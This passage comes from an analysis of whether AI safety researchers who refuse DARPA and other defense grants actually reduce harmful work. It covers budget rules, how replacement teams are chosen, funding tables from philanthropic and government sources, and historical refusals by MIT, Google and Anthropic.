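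If a team gives up a grant partway through, the agency can take back the money it has not paid out. It can give that money to a new project only if the two-year period is still open. Someone who thinks a program is harmful might therefore remove more money from it by quitting late than by declining at the start, though they would have done some of the work by then.

Agencies try hard not to let money expire. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) studied federal procurement contracts from 2004 to 2009 and found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of it. Information technology projects bought in that last week also received substantially lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice, which could keep some of its unused money for later technology projects,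 had no such surge in its technology spending.

The study covered contracts rather than research grants, and DARPA has two years to spend its money, which is longer than agencies with one-year budgets get. But the study suggests that a program manager with a few months left to spend the money is very unlikely to return it. It also suggests that a late refusal could lead to a worse purchase, since the manager has less time to choose.

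For AICRAFT and AI Forge, the deadline probably matters less. AI Forge's awards are subcontracts with Riverside Research, so DARPA has probably obligated the money to it before any university gets an offer. If a university declines, Riverside Research can offer a subcontract to another applicant, as long as its agreement with DARPA allows that. If a researcher withdraws from AICRAFT, AE Studio can lend its engineers to someone else. In both programs, refused money is more likely than usual to fund similar work.

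### How easily can the money move?

Congress divides the Defense Department's research budget into lines called program elements, each covering a group of related programs. Most of DARPA's basic research falls under a single line. DARPA can generally move money between projects in the same line without a formal budget change, so money that a researcher refuses from one basic-research project can easily pay for another in a different science.

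Moving money to a different line in the same account is called reprogramming. Over fiscal 2026, the department can move a total of up to $15 million into or out of a research line before it needs approval from the congressional defense committees. Moving money to a different account, for example from research to ammunition, is called a transfer and requires separate legal authority.

A single refused grant rarely comes near the threshold for asking Congress to approve a transfer. An AI Forge award is capped at $1.5 million, a tenth of the threshold, and the yearly share of an average MURI award is also about a tenth. The department could therefore move the money from basic research to work much closer to a weapon without asking Congress, unless it is starting a new program, which normally requires notice. Vaiana's defense of AICRAFT as basic research therefore applies only to what the money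 funds if the researcher accepts. The budget category does not guarantee that the money would stay in basic research if the researcher refused.

A program manager has good reasons to keep refused grant money in the program. The manager designed the program, has already defended its budget and may have other usable proposals on file. Giving the money to another program means asking colleagues to rearrange their plans and admitting that the first program can do without it. Small sums are therefore more likely to stay in the program than you would expect from the reprogramming rules alone, unless the refused project was the program's main purpose.

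### The cut to DARPA in 2007

When an agency spends too slowly, its managers may lose control over where the money goes. In 2007, the Pentagon's comptrollers, who oversee its budget, cut about $300 million, or roughly 10%, from DARPA's budget for the next fiscal year and planned to cut another $200 million the year after.

*Darpa Takes $300 Million Hit* describes the decision, drawing on an internal budget document obtained by the news service Inside Defense. DARPA's funding had risen quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the number of program managers had not kept up. The agency had also started to check regularly that projects were meeting their goals. The comptrollers approved of these reviews in principle, but noted that they had slowed the agency's spending.

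The same decision added $300 million for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a program to build new nuclear weapons. The matching sums are striking for anyone who hopes that refusing a research grant will reduce military spending, but they do not prove a direct transfer. A budget decision can include many cuts, any of which could have made room for the warhead money. The reporter asked what had happened to DARPA's unspent money and could not get a clear answer.

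The case does show how unspent money can affect the next year's budget. Before DARPA's money expired, the comptrollers treated its slow spending as evidence that the agency needed less, and the department could then use that part of DARPA's future budget for something else. A few refusals would hardly produce such a cut, since it would take 200 awards of $1.5 million to leave $300 million unspent. But the threat of a cut gives program managers another reason to find a replacement quickly.

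### Where did the money from terminated grants go?

Declined grants are hard to study because public spending databases record obligations, and a grant declined before signing never creates one. Someone with access to DARPA's files could compare the proposals that office directors approved with the awards that contracting officers later signed, then look for what the agency funded instead. But DARPA treats its selection records as protected information, so outside researchers cannot easily do this.

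The nearest public evidence comes from grants that the Defense Department itself terminated in 2025. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended programs, contracts and grants worth more than $580 million. According to Nextgov's *DOD cuts $580M in programs, contracts and grants* (2025), he estimated that this would save about $170 million, which the department could reallocate. The savings were probably smaller because the department had already spent some of the money and would not have owed some of the rest until later years. A team that quits a grant partway would also free much less than the grant's advertised value.

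Nextgov attributed almost half of the $580 million to a delayed personnel software program, while the Department of Defense put the grants alone at $360 million. These amounts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap or measure different things.

No published account traces the savings from a terminated grant to a particular weapon, program or research team. The terminated grants included $9 million for a university to develop "equitable AI and machine learning models." In Air University's *DOD to cut 580 million in spending*, Hegseth says, "I need lethal machine learning models, not equitable machine learning models," and promises, less specifically, that the savings will give soldiers what they need. If the money was spent as he wanted, none of it went to the original research.

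When the Defense Department terminated some projects, it also closed the program that funded them, so a runner-up in the grant competition could not take over the work. Nicholas Evans (2025), who lost three defense-funded projects, including one on AI policy for the Army, reported that the department had closed the whole Minerva Research Initiative, its social science program.

In other cases, the department objected to the university rather than the subject. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth Announces Additional $5.1 Billion in DOD Spending Cuts* describes a pause of more than $500 million for two universities, after cuts of $70 million at three others. Mike Stone of Reuters reported that the Pentagon had terminated grants at Harvard for research on military medicine, lasers and defenses against weapons of mass destruction, among other things. The defense software company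 Govini estimated that 103 grants worth about $14 million would stop in 2025. The department presumably still wanted much of this research and could have paid other universities to do it, but the reports do not show whether it did.

The Harvard terminations resemble a refusal more closely than the cuts to "equitable AI" do. When a team declines a grant, the program manager has usually just decided that the project is worth paying for and only needs another team to do it. Hegseth had no reason to look for another team when he cancelled research because he disliked its subject. An estimate based on the 2025 terminations would therefore probably be too high for how often declined money would leave the field. The terminations are also poor evidence about contracts that companies publicly refuse, and for those there are some records of who took over.

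The evidence that research money can go unspent is better outside defense. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the health department had withheld money in violation of the Impoundment Control Act, which restricts the executive branch's power to leave appropriated money unspent. In *New Data Show Trump Administration's Illegal, Targeted Withholding of Funds*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculated that agencies across the government had obligated about $26 billion less by July 31, 2025, than past years would have predicted, two months before the money expired.

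Agencies could still have obligated some of that $26 billion in August and September, when spending normally speeds up, and the total covers far more than research. But these cases weaken the assumption that the government always finds a use for its money. Before 2025, a researcher could reasonably have treated expiry as a small risk, mainly from late refusals. Since then, researchers have also had to consider whether the agency's political leadership wants the program to continue.

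## Who would take the money, and would they be less careful?

Even if the agency spends the refused money on similar research, the counterfactual argument holds only if another team can do the work and would be less careful than the team that refused. Economists have studied how easily a funder can find people to do the research it wants, but hardly anyone has studied how careful those people are.

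### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

If no runner-up already works on the subject, the agency has to attract researchers from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated what that costs in medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. Myers measured how closely each call for proposals resembled scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. From this he inferred how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics by a given amount.

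In his own account of the study, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers put the price of a 30% change of direction at roughly $4 million, which is more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. A 30% change is modest. ACSH, a US nonprofit that writes about science for the public, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. According to an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a comparably small move required four times the usual funds.

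Money mattered much less than how close the topic was to a scientist's existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. If AI researchers behave similarly, a replacement team will nearly always already work on something very close. A researcher can therefore reasonably guess who would get the grant by looking at who has recently published on the topic.

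Myers also checked whether the winners did different research. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four or five years. A team that enters a safety program mainly for the money may therefore do the work and then return to its old subject, so one refusal is less likely to permanently leave a research area to a careless team.

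A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and years of training, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly share the same software and hardware, so getting one to move probably costs less than $4 million. AICRAFT's use of general engineers depends on this flexibility. But much of what a specialist knows is which experiments are worth doing, and that takes a long time to learn in any field, so I expect closeness to the new topic to matter in AI too.

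Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, perhaps enough to make up for the grants' extra cost, so a replacement team would not necessarily be weak.

### More research, or better-paid researchers?

An agency that wants a scarce specialist can also offer higher pay. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds little to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used wage data from a large US household survey and found that a significant part of any increase in federal research spending went into higher wages. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

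Defense specialists gained the most. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column about the study, reported that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers in data from 1968 to 1994. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such rise. This suggests that defense spending caused the raises, because a general boom in engineering should have helped both groups.

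In the supply-and-demand formula, Goolsbee's specialists have a small *s*. When one of them refuses defense work, hardly anyone new enters the field, so the agency either has one fewer specialist or hires someone away from another employer. If it hires a civilian safety researcher, and the person who refused does civilian safety research instead, the two have in effect swapped jobs. The military project goes ahead, and the total amount of safety research stays about the same.

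Newer evidence makes it look easier to find additional people. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied industries in many developed countries and firms in France. Governments may fund research in industries that would have grown anyway, so the economists used predicted changes in defense research spending to isolate the effect of the public money. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6%. An earlier abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, put the increase at 4.3% and said that firms had employed more research staff, so the increase wasn't just higher pay.

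This is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee's claim that government research crowds out private research, though the two may describe different situations. A whole industry can recruit from other industries and train newcomers over several years, while a small specialty can't do so quickly.

Neither study provides much evidence about a single declined grant, because both concern changes in large budgets. Goolsbee's evidence also comes mostly from the Cold War, when the Pentagon received between 50% and 70% of federal research money and could change pay across an entire profession. A single AI Forge award will not change what AI researchers earn, so the program has to find people who want the grant at the salaries universities already pay.

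### How many people could do the work?

In 2025, organizations that specialize in AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical research and about 500 in policy and other non-technical work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Some specialties are small. Organizations that mainly do interpretability had about 120 people, and those that mainly work on controlling models that might act against their operators had 11.

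These counts are rough and almost certainly too low. They leave out people who do safety research at organizations without a safety label, which is common in universities. They also miss some staff at the organizations they include. For example, one university center listed with 10 technical staff had about 18.

The AI field as a whole is far larger. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by a European think tank, covers about 1.6 million AI professionals outside China. That total includes software developers who don't build advanced AI, and even people in non-technical jobs who are interested in it, so it greatly overstates the number who could take over a safety project. Interface's narrower category covers people who research, develop or apply deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Germany alone has over 17,000 of them, nearly 30 times the worldwide count of technical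 safety staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that about 26,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

A single DARPA program can have many possible replacements for one team and almost none for another. Plenty of machine-learning groups with no particular interest in catastrophic risk study how models fail under attack, and any of them might apply for a robustness grant. Far fewer could take over a project on containing a model that deliberately deceives its operators.

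Seniority narrows the pool further, because AI Forge needs a lead researcher who can run a university team. AI safety training programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, several times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. But many of these fellows are early in their careers, and the field is short of experienced researchers to supervise them. If an established safety researcher declines, the replacement is more likely to be a professor from a neighboring part of machine learning than a recent fellow.

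### What counts as careful?

That professor may be just as careful as the person who refused. To find out, one would need to look at what a team does, and four practices are specific enough to check:

- The team tests realistic threat models. A threat model sets out what an attacker knows, wants and is able to do. In AI Forge's challenge on corrupted training files, a careful team would explain its defense to outsiders and let them plant the files. A careless team might plant its own files and report that it had found them all.
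- It reports negative results, including the tests its method failed and the number of attempts it took to get a good result.
- It considers misuse before it publishes, and can point to something it delayed, changed or withheld. AI Forge's preference for open-source release leaves less room for this.
- It is willing to stop. Before starting, it writes down which results would make it pause, and it follows through if they occur.

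None of these practices requires a particular opinion about the military. A weapons contractor can test obsessively because soldiers will depend on the product, and a pacifist's experiments can be sloppy. The LessWrong commenter also said that the Department of Defense has a strong incentive to solve alignment, since it can't deploy systems that behave unpredictably. If so, the department also has a reason to choose careful teams, which weakens the commenter's case that refusal leads to worse work.

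No published study appears to compare defense-funded AI teams with teams that refuse defense money on any of these practices. Researchers could make part of the comparison using public papers, by having reviewers score the tests run by two groups working on the same problem without knowing who funded each. Willingness to stop would be much harder to study, because most projects never face that decision. For now, claims that replacements would be less careful rest on general reasoning about who refuses defense money and who doesn't.

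### If the scrupulous leave

The selection argument is that if the most scrupulous researchers refuse military money, those who still accept it are less scrupulous on average, so the military gets less careful work.

As an invented example, suppose 100 teams could do a project. Twenty have scruples about military work and average 8 out of 10 on the practices above, while the other 80 average 5. If the agency ignores care when it chooses, the winner scores 5.6 on average. If all 20 scrupulous teams refuse, that average falls to 5. The drop of 0.6 equals the share of teams that leave (0.2) times the 3-point gap between the groups.

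When only one scrupulous team refuses, the other 19 are still available. The refusing team's replacement scores about 5.6 on average, so care on that award falls by 2.4 points. This drop is larger than 0.6 because it is the change on a single award that would otherwise have gone to a careful team.

If scruples about military money have nothing to do with how people run experiments, those who decline it are no more careful on average than those who accept it, and it makes no difference who leaves. There is some reason to expect a difference, since a person who worries about misuse when choosing a funder may also worry about it when publishing. But people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to take defense money. AE Studio sought DARPA funding because it wanted more alignment research, so the teams that remain include some with strong safety motives.

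The next team in line may be one of those. Myers's finding about closeness suggests that a call for interpretability research will mostly attract people who already do interpretability. Many of them chose the subject because of safety, so a replacement in a narrow specialty like this is harder to find but more likely to share the refuser's concerns. A broad robustness program has more candidates, and the refuser knows less about their concerns.

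The sponsor's requirements can also make teams behave more alike. If a program manager sets the threat model, hires an independent group to attack every team's system and pays only when the system passes, a careless team has to meet the same standard as a careful one. Such milestones work best for testing and are less useful for revealing failures that nobody thought to test for. A schedule of deliverables also gives a team little encouragement to stop. A researcher who is considering declining a grant can check which of the four practices the call for proposals already requires, because their own care matters most for the others.

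### Safer systems and more capable weapons

A second-choice team may also be slower, which helps if the project is harmful. Carelessness does damage whether or not the project is harmful, so a researcher deciding whether to decline a grant has to weigh both effects.

Let *v* be the value of each unit of progress on a project, positive if progress makes the world safer and negative if it makes things worse. Suppose a careful, able team makes 10 units of progress, and its mistakes subtract 1 per unit. The replacement team makes 6 units, and its mistakes subtract 2 per unit. The careful team's total is 10 × (*v* − 1), and the replacement's is 6 × (*v* − 2). The careful team's total exceeds the replacement's by 4*v* + 2.

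| Project | *v* | Careful, able team | Careless, slower team | Advantage of the careful team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly makes systems safer | 3 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Modestly makes systems safer | 1.5 | 5 | −3 | 8 |
| Slightly harmful | −0.5 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Mainly makes weapons more capable | −3 | −40 | −30 | −10 |

On a project that clearly improves safety, the careful team is better on both counts. On the modest project, a careless team can turn useful research into a net loss. Suppose the team builds a detector for corrupted training files that works only on files the team planted itself. Military users who trust the detector may field a model they otherwise would not have, and be worse off than if nobody had done the research. The selection argument is most persuasive for projects like this, provided the sponsor's own tests wouldn't expose the fault.

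For the weapons project, the careful team does more harm because it makes more progress. Its weapons might misfire less often, but it produces more of them or finishes them sooner. This holds only if the replacement is slower. If the careless team also made 10 units of progress, its total would be −50, and the careful team would be the better choice by 10. The case for taking the job is even stronger for George, because his rival would work faster than he would.

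People who disagree about military AI will disagree about *v* even for the same project, such as AI Forge's challenge on systems that keep learning in the field. Someone who mainly values the added security has reason to want the most careful and capable team available. Rorvig would probably worry more about faster deployment. On that view, a fast and careful team is a greater threat than a slow replacement, because its success makes the system usable.

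## What would the researcher do instead, and who would pay?

Even a team that would do better work than its replacement has to decide whether a defense project is the best use of its time. Declining the grant frees time, but the time is worth much less if the team cannot pay for students, staff and computing. The value of the freed time (*T*) therefore depends on finding other money, and taking that money may deprive another safety project of its grant (*F*).

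### Four hours or a fifth of a year

The *opportunity cost* of an activity is the value of the best alternative a person gives up to do it. It can differ greatly between two people who spend the same hours. A professor who would otherwise finish an important interpretability paper gives up more than one who would otherwise sit on committees.

AICRAFT took almost no time away from researchers' other work. Applicants could fill in the form in under ten minutes, and a winner who refused would have saved only four hours, so any good reason to refuse had to be something other than time.

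An AI Forge award takes at least a fifth of the lead researcher's time, or 400 hours of a 2,000-hour working year. That is 100 times as much as AICRAFT requires. At the same share, a five-year award like those in the MURI program would take 2,000 hours, a full working year. Longer awards also tend to come with milestones, progress reports and review meetings, and later payments can depend on them. A researcher who has a better idea in the second year can't simply drop the project, and in AI the plan from the first year may be out of date by the third.

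Not all of those hours come out of safety research. AI Forge pays for release from teaching, so a professor might use the award to teach one course fewer. A professor who declined it would spend that time teaching, and *T* would be close to zero. Researchers can estimate *T* by asking what they would drop to make time for the project.

The lead researcher's hours are also a small part of the total. An award of $1.5 million can pay several postdocs and students, who do most of the experiments. Refusing the award frees these people for other safety work only if somebody else pays them. Otherwise the lab never hires them, or they leave. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, by Wei Yang Tham and colleagues, studied lab staff whose federal health grant came up for renewal and arrived at least 30 days late, and found that scientific talent leaves during such gaps. Good Science Project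 describes the study in *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*.

### How much research time goes on paperwork?

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, or FDP, is a group of US agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce the administrative burden of federal grants. It periodically asks lead researchers how they divide the research time they have for federal projects. In 2012, they estimated that 42% of it went on meeting requirements, which left 58% for research. Loma Linda University (2015) summarized the breakdown:

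- Preparing proposals took 15.4%.
- Administration before the award took 5.7%.
- Administration after the award took 13.6%.
- Writing reports took 7.6%.

The 2005 survey had given almost the same total, and a later round suggests little has improved since. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University put the share at 44.6% (VCU, 2020), and other respondents in the university's category put it at 46.6%.

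The burden these figures describe is a better reason not to apply for a grant than to turn one down, because a researcher who has an offer has already written the proposal. The research, the later administration and the reports still lie ahead. On the 2012 figures, administration and reports make up about 27% of that remaining time, or a little over 100 of AI Forge's 400 hours. A researcher who declines and applies for another federal grant also has to write a second proposal.

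The percentages are researchers' own estimates for federal grants of all kinds, so they don't show that defense grants involve more paperwork than civilian ones. Private funders can be much quicker. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, offers grants of up to $20,000, with an application that takes about 15 minutes and a decision in five days on average, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. But matching one AI Forge award would take 75 grants of $20,000.

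### Do scientists who lose a grant find other money?

No study follows researchers who declined defense grants, but economists have followed scientists who narrowly missed a grant and scientists whose field lost federal money.

The NIH gives each grant application a score and generally funds the best ones until the money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is about as good as one just below it, so if their applicants later publish at different rates, the grant is probably the reason. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied this idea to all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. The NIH doesn't follow the scores exactly, so they used the cutoff to predict who would get a grant instead of assuming that everyone above it did.

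Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase over the about 14 papers a scientist would have published without it. They attribute this to a competitive market for research funding, in which a scientist who misses one grant can turn to another source.

If that is right, a safety-minded researcher who declines a defense grant may lose little. They might do even better than the scientists in the study, who narrowly missed winning a grant, because they won theirs. But by the same finding, the replacement team would also have done much of its research without the money, so the refused grant would add less careless work than its size suggests. The grant might still change what the team studies, since Myers found that winners of targeted NIH grants spent a few years working closer to what the agency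 wanted.

Medical research has many funders, and a count of papers doesn't show whether a scientist had to give up an ambitious project for an easier one. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues looked more closely at where the replacement money came from. They had records of every research grant at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone each grant paid. They identified 61 narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. Because the cuts were temporary, they probably reflected budget politics rather than a lack of promising research. The economists compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on those fields with 16,700 whose fields had no such cut.

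The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%, less than their federal funding did. In fields where private money was available, their private funding rose by 29%. Across all fields it rose by 15%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Money from other sources, such as state governments and universities, did not make up the difference. A 29% rise in private funding can be small in dollars, since the average researcher in the study got 80% of their money from the federal government and 13% from private sources.

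The affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the losses were mainly in basic and highly cited work. The 15% estimate loses statistical significance under other reasonable assumptions about how errors cluster, but the fall in basic and highly cited papers remains significant. The researchers' chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, though the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Of their patents owned by private companies, over 40% belonged to the company funding the research.

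This loss is larger than the one Jacob and Lefgren found, probably because everyone in a field was looking for money at the same time. A single researcher who refuses a grant is more like Jacob and Lefgren's near misses. If every alignment researcher refused defense money, as the LessWrong commenter imagined, they would all approach the same foundations, and Babina and colleagues' results would be the better guide. The cuts reduced federal spending more than twice as much for researchers whose grants were at least two years old as for those with newer ones, so an individual can more easily turn down an award in the first year of another grant than in its last.

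The patents suggest another drawback of replacing the grant with private money. AI Forge wants its teams to release their results under open licenses, while a company may require rights over the work it funds. For AI safety, the likely companies include the ones whose systems need scrutiny. However, Babina and colleagues also count nonprofits as private funders, and a foundation has less reason than a company to withhold results.

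### Is money for AI safety scarce?

People who favor accepting defense grants argue that defense money for safety is scarce, so a safety-minded team should claim it before somebody else does. They also argue that safety money outside defense is scarce, so a researcher who refuses defense money will take a grant that another safety project needed. These claims concern separate pools of money, and either could be true without the other.

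Outside defense, the pool has grown very quickly. Manifund compiled these estimates in November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
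| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals include some double counting, because several of these funders give to one another, and many entries are best guesses. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its own figures are somewhat lower for 2025 but show the same growth. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

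Organizations that specialize in AI safety had about 1,100 staff in 2025, and philanthropists gave the field roughly half a million dollars per staff member that year. Some of that money went to universities and others outside that count, but the field as a whole does not seem short of funds.

**It is much less certain that a particular researcher could get any of this money.** The OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for its AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research, and its main open call for new safety work is for people who want to found organizations. Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academic research, had closed all three of its 2026 safety calls by August. A professor who needs $1.5 million for an existing university lab therefore has fewer options than one might expect from the total, though Lightcone Commons and a few others take applications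 all year.

Newcomers face more competition. One 2026 round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, or about 6%. A fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down) chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Well-known groups do better and often have several funders at once. FAR.AI, a safety research lab, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

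How much money one applicant takes from others depends on whether the funder's budget can grow. In the $1 million round, one more winner meant less for everyone else. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons expected $15–25 million in its first round and now expects about $45 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's increase was partly due to Moskovitz joining the round as a second donor, not only to good applications. Still, funders that can double a budget during a round are unlikely to drop a good project because of one more strong applicant.

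The scarcer resource may be people who can evaluate projects. The forum post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on very few advisers. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The advertisement may overstate the shortage, but Manifund's figures are consistent with it. Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff working on AI, and its 2026 grants come to $13 million for each of them. At that rate, a $1 million grant takes about four weeks of staff time, including support staff. *F* might then consist mainly of the other grants the staff could have made in that time.

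The philanthropic money also depends unusually heavily on how AI companies fare. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic has since done. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher.

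Defense budgets do not depend directly on those share prices, so a lab with both kinds of funding is safer than a lab with only one. But defense funding has its own risks. In 2025, for example, Hegseth terminated some researchers' grants.

Civilian government money is harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, but that includes contributions from foundations and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, a researcher looking for civilian federal money on these topics may end up back at a defense program, because the National Science Foundation is partnering with DARPA on AI Forge.

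Defense money for safety is scarcer than philanthropic money. If AI Forge made one award of $1.5 million for each of its 15 research challenges, a cycle would cost $22.5 million, about 1% of what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. The 2026 MURI competition, which covers many sciences besides AI, totaled $150 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in August.

The scarcity of defense money gives a safety-minded team a reason to take it only if the rival applicants care less about safety, or if the agency would otherwise spend the money on something else. In a specialized program, though, the runner-up may be safety-minded too.

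### What do other funders do when one pays?

A funder that sees someone else paying for a project can spend its own money elsewhere. Something similar happened at DARPA in 2004, when the government cut the agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One stated reason was that companies were paying for more university research.

Economists have studied the same response in foreign aid. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010) that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. At the low end, a dollar of aid still raised total health spending by 57 cents, while at the high end total spending fell slightly and the aid in effect paid for something else. Other researchers have since disputed how robust the estimate is, and a government with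 a single treasury can move money more easily than a foundation can respond to a DARPA award. Still, the range is too wide to assume that one funder's dollar replaces exactly one dollar of another's.

A safety team that takes $1 million from a defense agency may say that this frees $1 million of philanthropy. GiveWell's two questions also apply to that claim: how likely the other funder is to pay, and what its money would otherwise fund.

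Suppose the team's project is worth 8, and a foundation's next-best project, which also costs $1 million, is worth 6. If the team refuses the defense grant, the agency buys something worth 2. If nobody funds the team, it can still do work worth 1 with its own time.

If the foundation would have funded the team, accepting the defense money does free $1 million for the foundation's other project. Both projects go ahead, for a total of 14. If the team refuses, the foundation funds the team's project and drops the other one, while the agency makes its alternative purchase, for a total of 10. Accepting is better by 4, which is the value of the foundation's other project (6) minus that of the agency's purchase (2). The team's own project doesn't contribute to this gain, because it happens either way.

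If the foundation would not have funded the team, accepting the grant frees no philanthropic money, because the foundation pays for its other project either way. The total for accepting is again 14, while refusing now gives 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. Accepting is better by 5, and the gain comes from the team's own project.

But the foundation may have had a good reason to say no. If it judged correctly that the team's project was worth only 4, accepting gives 10 and refusing gives 9.

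| | Foundation would fund the team | Foundation would not, project worth 8 | Foundation would not, project worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting: team's project | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Accepting: foundation's other project | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total for accepting** | **14** | **14** | **10** |
| Refusing: team's work | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusing: foundation's other project | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Refusing: agency's alternative purchase | 2 | 2 | 2 |
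| **Total for refusing** | **10** | **9** | **9** |
| Gain from accepting | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A team can't count its own project and the philanthropic money freed by the defense grant as two separate benefits. Adding them would credit the grant with a gain of 14, but the true gain is 4 or 5. If the team estimates a 50% chance of the foundation funding a project worth 8, the average gain is 4.5.

What the agency would otherwise fund matters as much as the foundation's decision. If the agency would have funded another safety team whose project adds 6 instead of 2, every gain in the table falls by 4. Accepting the grant then makes no difference if the foundation would have paid, and is 3 worse than refusing if the team's own project is worth only 4.

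These numbers leave out that a foundation whose money is freed by a defense grant can choose from a wider range of projects than DARPA can. MacAskill argued that a donor can give to the best cause available, whereas someone in a particular job is limited to what the job involves. He cited estimates that the best health programs in developing countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median program. DARPA has to spend AI Forge's money on its own list of challenges, but a foundation can pay for policy research, international cooperation or a technical idea that no agency would consider. If the foundation would otherwise have funded the team, and its wider choice makes the other project worth 20 instead of 6, the gain from accepting the grant rises from 4 to 18.

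The same freedom means the money may leave the field. Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes, some unrelated to AI, and could spend the freed million on any of them. If its grantmakers are already short of time, the million may go unspent until one of them has four weeks to spare.

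## What happened when institutions and companies did refuse?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what agencies, rival teams and foundations would probably do if a researcher refused. In four well-known cases, people or institutions publicly refused military work, and some record exists of what followed. The work continued each time, though not always quickly or on the same terms. MIT gave up its missile guidance laboratory in the early 1970s. Thousands of scientists pledged in the 1980s to take no money for missile defense. Google left a drone-video project in 2018, and in February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, turned down new contract terms from the Department of Defense.

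### MIT's missile laboratory

In the 1960s, MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Apollo moon missions and the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The lab and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other large defense lab, together accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*.

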